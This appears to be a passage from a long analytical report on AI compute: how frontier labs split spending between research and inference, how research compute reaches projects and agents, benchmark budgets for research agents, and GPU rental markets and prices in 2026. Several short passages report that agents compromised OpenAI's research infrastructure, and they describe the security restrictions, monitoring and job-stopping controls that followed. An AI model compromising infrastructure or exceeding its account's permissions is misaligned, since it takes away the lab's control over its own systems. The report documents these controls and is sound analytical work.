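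MiniMax's higher figure depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the final-run share falls to 12.2% (range 6.4% to 23.5%). That is a lower bound because the total still includes MiniMax's video research. Epoch AI elsewhere lists $142 million of R&D compute for just the first nine months of 2025, almost the same as Denain and Wu's figure for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax's full-year spending was higher and its final-run share was lower.

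Z.ai's true share may also be below 12.3%, because its total covers only computing services from other companies and leaves out the equipment Z.ai owns and leases. Both shares are uncertain because the main text of Denain and Wu's article assumes 5 to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, while the appendix assumes 1 to 10%. The lower range would make that part of a run about three times as expensive.

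Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit. With three companies and wide error bars, I wouldn't read much into the differences. The theory still matters for outside buyers, because reproducing a known result takes much less compute than the original lab needed to find it, whereas competing on new ideas also takes compute for the experiments that fail.

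### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $16.3 billion compute bill on R&D in 2025, or roughly half, compared with nearly three-quarters in 2024. Spending on R&D compute still grew by around 60%, but the rest of the bill, which was mostly or entirely inference, grew more than fourfold. Revenue rose about 3.5 times, from $3.7 billion to $13 billion. The $13 billion figure is from *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

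Final runs probably took an even smaller share of R&D compute in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new methods of post-training, the stage that refines a model after pre-training, let OpenAI reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Those methods needed a lot of testing, so money saved on the final run could go to experiments. The article also includes a $9 billion projection for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, slightly above the later estimate.

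Anthropic's 2025 figures come from press reports. According to Epoch AI, The Information reported that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI takes to be all of its R&D compute. Its inference spending is estimated from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies that serving customers cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. Some of that may have paid for things other than chips, in which case R&D's share was a little higher than the table shows.

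| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two Chinese companies had few customers in this period (MiniMax's revenue was $53 million and Z.ai's $27 million), which is enough to explain their very high shares.

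The best evidence for 2026 is Anthropic's filing to go public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to R&D and less than an estimated third went to serving customers. If there was no other large category, R&D's share was more than two-thirds, up from 60% in 2025. Anthropic's split seems to have moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's revenue was growing much faster.

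The filing's split is surprising, and it is plausible only if Anthropic's margin on inference was 80% or more for much of the half-year, or if Anthropic books some inference, such as free use of Claude, under another heading. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) gives revenue figures from the filing that come to $16.2 billion for the first half. A third of the compute bill is about $3 billion, so serving customers cost less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue, a margin above 80%. Research & Development World reports that SemiAnalysis put the margin on Anthropic's inference at more than 70% in May and later at above 85% for one model, Opus 4.8. At 70%, inference would have cost $4.9 billion, over half the bill.

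No comparable split seems to be public for the third quarter, when Anthropic's compute bill reached $9.9 billion. If serving customers still cost under 19 cents per dollar, it took about $3.1 billion of that and left up to $6.7 billion for R&D, an annual rate of about $27 billion. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 would put $25 billion into R&D if the company kept its even split from 2025, which it may not have done. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, proposes publicly tracking three things, including compute allocation, so outsiders may eventually have to rely less on estimates.

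### The size of the research pool

The end of 2025 is the latest date with both an estimate of OpenAI's fleet and a figure for its R&D share. An R&D share of half the estimated 1.74 million H100e is 870,000, close to Epoch AI's round figure of 900,000. Halving both ends of the fleet's 90% range gives 630,000 to 1.1 million.

That range doesn't account for uncertainty in the 50% share. The figure describes the whole of 2025, so if inference grew faster than research during the year, R&D had less than half of the chips by December. The earlier $9 billion projection, however, would make the share 55%. A share of 40% to 60% would widen the range to between 500,000 and 1.3 million H100e, though the fleet and share estimates would both have to be too high or both too low to reach either end. If final runs took no more than a tenth of R&D compute, as in 2024, at least about 780,000 H100e remained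 for experiments on average.

The same calculation gives Anthropic about 710,000 H100e (60% of 1.19 million), with a range of 510,000 to 1.03 million. As with its total fleet, the lower half of that range looks more likely. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind has on the order of a million H100e of R&D compute, but this is a weak inference from Alphabet's spending on shared AI research. There is no useful published split for Meta Superintelligence Labs or SpaceXAI.

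OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is smaller in research compute than in total compute, about 1.2 to 1 compared with 1.5 to 1. Each company probably had at least half a million H100e for R&D.

### Dollars, unreleased models and staff use

The split is measured in dollars, so using it to estimate the number of research chips assumes that a research chip-hour costs the same as an inference chip-hour. If OpenAI paid 20% more for its research capacity, half the money bought only 45% of the chips, or 790,000 H100e. If it paid 20% less, the research pool was 970,000 H100e. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the fleet.

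The problem is more serious for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, because about half of its bill went to short-term compute at premium prices. Suppose, for illustration, that short-term chips cost twice as much as the others and that research took two-thirds of the money. Research would have had 56% of the chips if it got all the expensive ones, and 78% if customers got the expensive ones first. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its contracted capacity is in use. Anthropic is also starting to lease equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. It accounts for these leases more like investments than like cloud bills, so its future compute expenses may not be comparable with the ones above.

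Denain and Wu note that experiments usually achieve lower utilization than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D money in 2024, but they would account for about 17.5% of the computation if experiments ran at half the utilization of final runs. Lower utilization doesn't shrink the pool a lab can hand out, since a grant consists of chips and time. But multiplying 870,000 H100e by a chip's peak speed would overstate the computation done for research. An outsider's experiments would have the same idle time.

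It is harder to say how much of the pool is free for research. Experimental compute is what remains after subtracting the final runs of released models, so it includes abandoned flagship models, product updates that never shipped and tests for particular customers, along with basic research. Denain and Wu also leave out models that companies sold to customers without a public release, although they doubt that this changes the results much. A lab can't give all of this compute to a new project without delaying a product. For example, if a third of OpenAI's experimental compute were tied to products, about 520,000 H100e would be left for everything else, but there is no public evidence for any particular fraction.

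Inference by the lab's own people and agents could instead raise the estimate. When a researcher asks a model to write code for an experiment, the lab can count the chips as inference, because a finished model is running, or as R&D, because the purpose is research. The same ambiguity applies to synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, where much of the work is running the model to produce attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it classifies these uses. Each 5% of its fleet that it counted as inference but used for research would add 87,000 H100e to the pool. This category was probably larger in 2026 than in 2025, because agents were doing more of the labs' coding.

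## How research compute reaches people, projects and AI agents inside a lab

OpenAI had perhaps 870,000 H100e for research and development at the end of 2025. Leaders divide this pool among research areas and projects, managers adjust the shares, and researchers and their agents start the jobs that run on the chips. Nearly all public information about this process comes from OpenAI, and the other four frontier labs may do it differently.

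### From leadership to a running job

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described how the company's research leaders allocate compute in a 2025 podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. Every one to two months, he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, and the compute allocation follows the ranking. OpenAI then had about 500 people in research. Some projects get no compute, and Chen said that telling those teams was the hardest part of the job. He also said that people try to make "backroom deals" for GPUs, so the official allocation may differ somewhat from what each team uses.

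By mid-2026, OpenAI was concentrating its compute on fewer projects. In another interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen named three research organizations: pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training. Each contributes around three to five bets to the main roadmap, and leadership gives these bets "big swaths of compute". Managers also get flexible pools of compute, which they can use to support ideas they believe in or to adjust the prescribed allocations. A researcher with an unfashionable idea can therefore try to convince either leadership or a manager with spare compute.

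A lab doesn't always allocate the compute it promises a team. In 2023, OpenAI said that over four years it would give 20% of the compute it had secured so far to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. A half-dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team received far less than that, through a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. A fifth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 would have been about 20,000 H100e. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that allocating compute causes the company's most intense internal conversations, because every team has people whose productivity depends directly on their compute.

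Public information is scarcest on how compute is divided within teams. On most large shared clusters, scheduling software does this. A researcher submits a job and specifies how many chips it needs, and the job waits in a queue until enough are free and the team has quota left. Urgent jobs can often jump the queue or interrupt less important ones. The labs presumably do something similar, but they don't publish their current team quotas, waiting times or the largest job a researcher can start without approval. That last limit matters a lot for AI agents, because an agent using a researcher's account might be able to start any job the researcher could.

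### What it takes to run the agents

An agent needs inference compute to run its model and separate chips to run the experiments it launches. Its inference compute grows with the number of tokens it reads and writes, but its experiments can use far more or far less compute than that. An agent could write a training script for a few dollars' worth of tokens and then run it on 1,000 H100s for a day, which would cost about $66,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Another agent could spend thousands of dollars on tokens while fixing infrastructure code and never start an experiment.

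The best data on the first kind come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent inference a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, valued at the per-token API prices that outside customers pay. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its figures cover most use of agents.

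OpenAI also measured how long the agents ran. Before June 2026, their total running time was less than the research staff's total working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for each workday of human labor. That is roughly one agent running day and night for every person, although some researchers run many agents at once and others run few.

Epoch AI found that the spending had recently been doubling about once a month. On a weblog, the software developer Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher's spending was about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August, which works out to a doubling about every five weeks.

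At $2.74 an hour, $7,000 a day would rent about 106 H100s running constantly:

$7,000 ÷ (24 × $2.74) ≈ 106

That overstates the hardware behind the tokens, because API prices include the developer's profit margin. Nobody has published OpenAI's margin on these models, but estimates for Anthropic in 2026 were roughly 70% to 85%. OpenAI probably pays less than $2.74 for an H100e-hour, since its 2025 cloud bill implied about $1.70 by the end of that year. The table shows how much these assumptions change the estimate.

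| Assumption | Median researcher, $600 a day (H100e) | 90th percentile, $7,000 a day (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| No margin, $2.74 per hour | 9 | 106 |
| 70% margin, $1.70 per hour | 4 | 51 |
| 70% margin, $2.74 per hour | 3 | 32 |
| 85% margin, $2.74 per hour | 1 | 16 |

Spending at list prices also depends on how efficiently the software handles tokens. An agent repeatedly sends the model much of the same text, and developers charge less for text the model has recently processed, a discount known as prompt caching. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models design experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) cut one agent's API costs about fivefold with a small change that made better use of caching, without affecting the agent's measured performance. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran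 100 coding agents that used $1.3 million of inference in a month, and that an optimized setup would have reduced this to about $300,000. By the same no-margin conversion, those sums would rent about 660 and 150 H100s.

These figures also give a rough floor for the whole research organization. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another 40% used at least $600, the average was at least $940. For 500 people that is $470,000 a day, or about 7,100 H100s at $2.74 an hour, which is less than 1% of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025. The true average was probably several times higher, because the heaviest users may have used far more than $7,000, and the research staff may have grown. Even ten times the floor would have been only 8% of R&D compute, so coding agents probably used much less compute than experiments did in August. If the spending keeps doubling monthly, that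 will change. Seven doublings from the floor would exceed all of the 2025 R&D compute, so either growth has to slow within months or agents will start using chips that would otherwise run experiments.

OpenAI's data on the second kind of compute are much vaguer. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI says this is correlated with use of its coding agents but notes that its available compute also grew a lot over the period. It doesn't say how many GPUs the experiments used or how many of the experiments were started by an agent.

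### How quickly an allocation can change

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and OpenAI required it to run only in higher-security environments. The following week, in the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analyzed, the GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

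OpenAI doesn't give GPU counts, but its three percentages are enough to work out the shares. If a 17.2% increase in the other models' GPUs replaced 85% of a 59.2% decrease in Astra's, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many. Astra's share of these jobs therefore fell from about 25% to 11% within a week, while the total shrank by only about 2%. Leadership reviews are one to two months apart, so either leaders made an exception or people lower down had enough freedom to move the chips themselves. OpenAI mentions reports of researchers finding other uses for compute that the new rules had freed, which supports the second explanation. It calls the pattern "consistent with substitution", which seems suitably cautious for one episode.

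OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that a significant number of other workloads would stay paused until they met the new security standard. Safety and alignment work would move to the new environments first. A project's access to chips can therefore depend on its security arrangements as well as its priority rank. OpenAI can also revoke a grant outright, because the controls described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) include a way to stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

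The new safeguards use compute too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a lab has to set aside about 120 chips for an agent that needs 100 for its own inference.

### What outside researchers give agents

The budgets in published tests are far smaller, and most of the tests account for the two kinds of compute separately.

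In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents one of the larger budgets. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days, $3,000 of API credit and separate GPU credits per question. The papers' own authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference. The agents ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments and handled the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

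A budget of $3,000 over six days is $500 a day, less than the median OpenAI researcher was using by August. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, reports that two agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235, although they could see their remaining budget and were encouraged to use it. A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, spent all $3,000 in just over two days and couldn't use the remaining 100 hours or so. Giving the agents ten times as much would probably not have helped, because the reviewers criticized their judgment. The agents tested ambitious ideas on tiny datasets, dropped them within hours and then kept polishing weak negative results.

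Other tests give agents less compute. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) allowed a single GPU for up to 24 hours and $10 to $20 of API credit, so that researchers without a cluster could repeat the test. Its agent, running GPT-5, beat the baseline methods in only one of 15 runs, and its performance leveled off after about nine hours. Among the earlier tests whose budgets the paper lists, RE-Bench stands out for allowing 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, equivalent to eight H100s, for 8 to 32 hours. Two newer tests, *RSIGym* (2026) and *EvalResearchBench* (2026), set their limits in dollars.

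| Test | Agent's own inference | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | $3,000 | Separate GPU credits, hundreds of GPU-hours used |
| *ResearchGym* | $10–20 | One GPU for up to 24 hours |
| *TasteVal* | No cap on tokens | 40 H100-hours |
| *RSIGym* | Billed separately | $500, or $1,000 in a few runs |
| *EvalResearchBench* | $100 | $100 for development testing |

If the agent in *RSIGym* spent its entire $500 on renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would get about 180 H100-hours. That would run eight H100s for less than a day.

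### How well agents use experimental compute

The case for giving agents more GPUs depends on what they do with them, which *TasteVal* measures. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended tasks similar to work at frontier labs, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second, fixed model writes the code and runs it on one H100, so the test separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each run ends after 40 H100-hours or 120 hours of real time.

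They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding model. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. A model's score is its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same result

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while a run with a human expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. If the Opus 5.5 run used its GPU for the full 40 hours, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, the GPU accounted for $100 of the $282 and tokens for the rest.

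The test gives each run one GPU and one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 means reaching the same result as a human expert in less than half the time on that GPU. It doesn't show that 1,000 H100s under Opus 5.5 are worth 2,300 under a human expert, because a large cluster lets a researcher try many things at once, which is less useful than having more rounds in which to learn from results. The tasks also come with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of them, the multipliers of two older models fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

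Opus 4.8, which failed both open-ended assignments, had a multiplier of 0.84 in *TasteVal*, close to the experts. So an agent can be nearly as good as a strong researcher at using 40 GPU-hours on a well-defined problem and still waste a larger allocation on a vague one. Opus 5.5 may have narrowed that gap, but Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in any model's official submission, including Opus 5.5's. The human experts' submissions didn't have one either.

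Tokens may partly substitute for GPUs. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, it used its GPU time 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose 53%. The interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may not be real. If it is, a lab that is short of chips for large experiments could get more out of its chips by spending more on inference.

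### How large an internal grant could be

No frontier lab has published the size of a compute grant to a team, a person or an AI agent. Public evidence provides only rough reference points, most of them for OpenAI.

The R&D pool at the end of 2025 works out to an average of 2,900 H100e for each of 300 projects, or 1,700 for each of 500 researchers. The real distribution must be very uneven, because the pool includes the training of flagship models. If, for illustration, the 9 to 15 main bets across the three organizations took half of the compute, each would have 29,000 to 48,000 H100e, and the other projects would average about 1,500. The project and researcher counts come from interviews six months apart, and Chen gave no figure for the main bets' share of compute.

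| Reference point | Approximate size (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Agent inference of a 90th-percentile OpenAI researcher, August 2026 | 16–106 |
| Inference of one engineer's 100 agents, at list prices | 150–660 |
| Average R&D compute per OpenAI researcher, end of 2025 | 1,700 |
| Average R&D compute per OpenAI project, end of 2025 | 2,900 |
| One main bet, if such bets took half of the pool | 29,000–48,000 |
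| Estimated cluster for training GPT-4.5, 2024 | 40,000–100,000 |

Only the first two rows describe what agents consumed, and they count only inference. An agent's experiments would most likely use the quota of the person or team it works for, which might be anything from a few chips to a few thousand. OpenAI says people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up a project. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. An agent with sole control of thousands of chips would therefore have been unusual in mid-2026, unless the lab was deliberately testing one.

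A lab could still easily make a larger grant. Ten thousand H100e is about 1% of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025, or a little more than three average projects use. Leadership would have to take it from other teams, but after the Astra restrictions, OpenAI moved about 13% of the GPUs in the affected workloads within a week.

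## How GPU capacity is sold: on-demand, spot and long-term contracts

Outside buyers have no fleet of their own, so they usually have to rent chips. They can rent from a hyperscaler (a very large general cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) or a neocloud (a newer company, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out GPUs). Their options depend on the price and on how long they will commit.

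### Who bears the risk

With on-demand rental, the customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. The provider bears the cost of idle chips and charges more per hour to cover it. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), providers usually set a fixed on-demand price and change it only when too many chips are idle or nearly all are busy. The price can stay flat for months while the chips run out, so the share of chips in use is a better sign of demand than the price.

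Spot capacity is what remains after other customers have taken theirs. The provider can reclaim it at short notice, so it is normally cheap and suits jobs that save their progress often and can restart. The discount can disappear in a shortage. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for spot access to Amazon's servers with B200s, a Blackwell chip.

A reservation or contract fixes the number of chips, the price and the dates. Most contracts of a year or more are take-or-pay, so the customer owes the full amount whether or not it uses the chips.

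| Way of renting | Usual length | Provider's main risk | Customer's main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | Hours, reclaimable at short notice | Low prices | Losing the chips in the middle of a job |
| On-demand | By the hour | Idle chips | Finding nothing available |
| Short reservation | Up to three months | Finding the next customer | Paying for a block it can't fill |
| Mid-term contract | Three months to three years or so | A lower price at renewal | Paying for idle chips |
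| Long-term contract | Four to five years | Late construction or a customer that can't pay | Being locked in when prices fall |

The choice between on-demand and a one-year contract depends mainly on how steadily the customer can use the chips. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $1.45 to $1.95 per H100-hour for one-year contracts in October 2025 and $2.20 to $3.00 for on-demand rental. At the midpoints, $1.70 and $2.60, the contract was cheaper only for a customer who kept the chips busy at least 65% of the time. Providers also typically ask for 25% of the contract price in advance. A thousand H100s for a year at $1.70 an hour would cost $14.9 million, with $3.7 million due up front.

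Labs are much better placed to accept these terms. A company with hundreds of research projects can nearly always find another use for an idle block of chips, but a university group with one project can't.

Labs dominate the longest contracts. According to SemiAnalysis, typical four-to-five-year deals cover 50 or 100 megawatts, or about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years, though in 2026 some accepted terms longer than four years and paid more than 20% upfront to secure capacity. Customers outside the AI labs also tend to use one-year contracts, so the one-year price is the most relevant for a well-funded outside buyer.

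### Why providers that borrow want long contracts

A provider has to pay for its chips before it earns anything from them, and neoclouds largely borrow the money. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026 (Dina 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Its interest costs for the quarter were $846 million, equal to 23% of its revenue and four times its operating income.

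Payments under a long-term contract stay the same when rental prices fall. According to SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 contracts cost $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. If a provider bought H100s in late 2023 and rented them out a year at a time, its income per chip would have fallen by about 43% in two years. With a five-year contract at the 2023 price, the provider's income would not have changed, and by October 2025 the customer would have been paying about 75% more than the going rate.

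Lenders charge less when a customer has already committed to payments that will cover the debt. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes loans secured by the equipment and the payments due under customer contracts. Dina reports that CoreWeave was preparing another such loan in November 2026, and that the yield discussed in early talks was 7% to 7.5%, about half that on its junk bonds. Those bonds are backed only by the company's general ability to pay. CoreWeave's finance chief said it didn't intend to sell more unsecured debt at junk-bond yields through 2027.

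This difference in interest rates is large enough to affect rental prices. If a provider borrows $30,000 per GPU, paying seven percentage points less interest saves it $2,100 a year, or 24 cents per GPU-hour. That is about a tenth of the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026. The provider could pass on part of the saving to a customer who signs for five years, but it can't get the cheaper loan if its customers can leave at any time.

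Customers also finance some of the construction through prepayments and deposits. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of these over the three months after its November results.

Large companies sometimes guarantee a neocloud's income too. SemiAnalysis says hyperscalers commonly sign the contract with the neocloud and resell the capacity to an AI lab, which lets the neocloud borrow against the hyperscaler's credit rating. Under an order worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia must pay through April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. CoreWeave therefore has less reason to discount idle chips for small buyers.

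### How much is under contract

CoreWeave does little besides rent out AI computing, so its accounts give the clearest measure of how much rental capacity customers have committed to. Customer commitments produced 98% of its revenue in 2025, up from 96% in 2024 and 88% in 2023. The average contract lasted about five years.

On-demand sales made up the remaining 2% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, or about $103 million. That was almost four times the 2023 figure of about $27 million, though their share of revenue fell sharply. At $2.74 an hour, $103 million would pay for roughly 4,300 H100s running all year. CoreWeave's on-demand business was therefore probably smaller than some single research clusters, although the company had more than 850 megawatts of active power by the end of the year.

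CoreWeave's customers are also few and large, though the company has diversified somewhat. Microsoft alone provided 67% of revenue in 2025, and no other customer reached 10%. At the start of that year, one customer made up 85% of CoreWeave's backlog (contracted revenue it has yet to earn), but by the end none made up more than 35%. In MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator counted ten customers that had each committed at least $1 billion.

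| Date | CoreWeave's contracted backlog |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $15 billion |
| End of 2025 | $66.8 billion |
| End of June 2026 | about $104 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave (2026) defines backlog as contracted services it has yet to deliver, plus other amounts it expects to earn under committed contracts. The total depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity on time, and in November 2025 it announced delays at sites that an outside data center company was building.

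Much of the backlog must be for chips that aren't running yet. CoreWeave earned $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $14.6 billion. Assuming that contracts still average about five years, new contracts for every running chip would be worth about $73 billion, so at least $59 billion of the backlog, or 45%, would be for future capacity. New data centers can therefore open with few or no chips left to rent. CoreWeave's active power rose to 1.5 gigawatts by the end of June (Constellation Research, *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*), but in August CEO Michael Intrator still described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

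CoreWeave's contracted share is probably near the top of the range. SemiAnalysis names Runpod and Lambda as companies that successfully offer a lot of flexible capacity. It also says most GPU rental happens on contracts of at least six months, but gives no percentage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google report backlogs that cover ordinary cloud services as well as GPUs, so their accounts don't show how much GPU capacity is under contract. A contracted share of 80% to 98% seems reasonable for the whole market, but the 80% figure is a guess.

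### The 2026 shortage

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% in five months, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to more than $2 by late January and $2.35 in March. In late 2025, most people in the industry had expected prices to keep falling as providers installed more Blackwell chips. The figures are midpoints of SemiAnalysis' survey ranges. The March range was $2.00 to $2.70, so some customers were paying about a third more than others for the same chip and contract length.

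SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to demand from AI agents, open-weight models, and image and video generation. Supply was also tighter than expected. Memory chips cost several times more than a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts. Some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected them to be profitable.

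Chips were harder to find than prices alone suggest. On-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February through April. Customers who had on-demand chips kept them because they might not be able to get them back. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a tiny order by a lab's standards, half the providers it asked had none. Some neoclouds stopped selling single servers, and some customers sublet parts of their own clusters. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

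The labs made capacity harder for everyone else to get. They renewed their existing H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips didn't return to the market, and they also signed shorter contracts while waiting for their own large sites to open. Smaller buyers normally look for one-year contracts, so they were competing directly with companies that could spend billions.

SemiAnalysis, which helps arrange GPU rentals and sells price data, benefits from a busy market, and CoreWeave benefits when customers think capacity is scarce. But evidence from buyers also suggests that capacity was scarce. Anthropic paid premium prices for about half of its third-quarter compute. An estimate from Epoch AI, which rents out no chips, suggests that demand was growing faster than supply. Stewart reported in June that Emberson and Sevilla estimated the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing 3 to 4 times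 a year and demand about 10 times, though they considered direct comparison difficult.

Prices were still high in the autumn. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6% in 30 days, while the median advertised on-demand rate that week was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" hourly prices for 28 November of $2.95 for an H100, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, a later Blackwell model.

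### Why price trackers disagree

The various H100 trackers differ by less than a factor of two, but the B200 figures differ by almost a factor of four.

| Measure | Date | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | – |
| SemiAnalysis, composite index | March 2026 (H100), April 2026 (B200) | $2.80 | $3.68 |
| Amazon spot price in SemiAnalysis' account | Early 2026 | – | $14 |
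| Index of completed neocloud rentals | 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | – |
| Median advertised on-demand rate | 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 | – |
| "Implied" rental price | 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $9.52 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between advertised prices and the prices customers pay. Advertised rates are easy to collect, but nobody has to pay them, and large customers negotiate their prices privately. The October median of $3.53 came from 36 rates at 34 providers, so a small company with ten GPUs could count as much as one with 10,000. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to larger volumes. EconoTimes cautions against comparing the two directly, since they use different data and cover different periods, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising.

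Price also depends on contract length. In the second half of 2023, SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 was $6.62, more than twice the $2.65 to $3.30 that SemiAnalysis reported for a one-year contract. The composite combines prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces, and gives the most weight to hyperscalers, which generally charge more.

An index can also fail to show a shortage. SemiAnalysis' composite fell from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose 38% and on-demand chips sold out. SemiAnalysis chooses sources whose prices tend to move, but it also rejects sudden jumps that look implausible and carries a provider's last price forward for a limited time when new data are missing. Those rules make sense for filtering errors, but in a sold-out market there may be no chips to rent at the posted price.

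The B200 figures are harder to reconcile. The $9.52 price came seven months after the $3.68 price, but H100 prices didn't rise similarly in that time. SemiAnalysis bases its B200 composite on prices collected online, not on survey data. EconoTimes doesn't explain how the publisher of the implied price calculates it. In the same series, the H200 costs $6.88, or 2.3 times as much as the H100, although its premium on three-year contracts was only about 23% in August 2025. At that ratio, $6.88 looks more like the price of the last few available chips than the price of a typical rental, and it might also reflect demand for the H200's extra memory.

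Adjusting for speed closes part of the price gap between the chips. A B200's 8-bit rating is no higher than the GB200's 2.53 H100e, so the implied price of $9.52 an hour comes to at least $3.76 per H100e-hour. At that price, an outside buyer would have gotten less arithmetic per dollar from a B200 than from an H100 at $2.95, although the B200's faster memory could still make it the better choice for inference.

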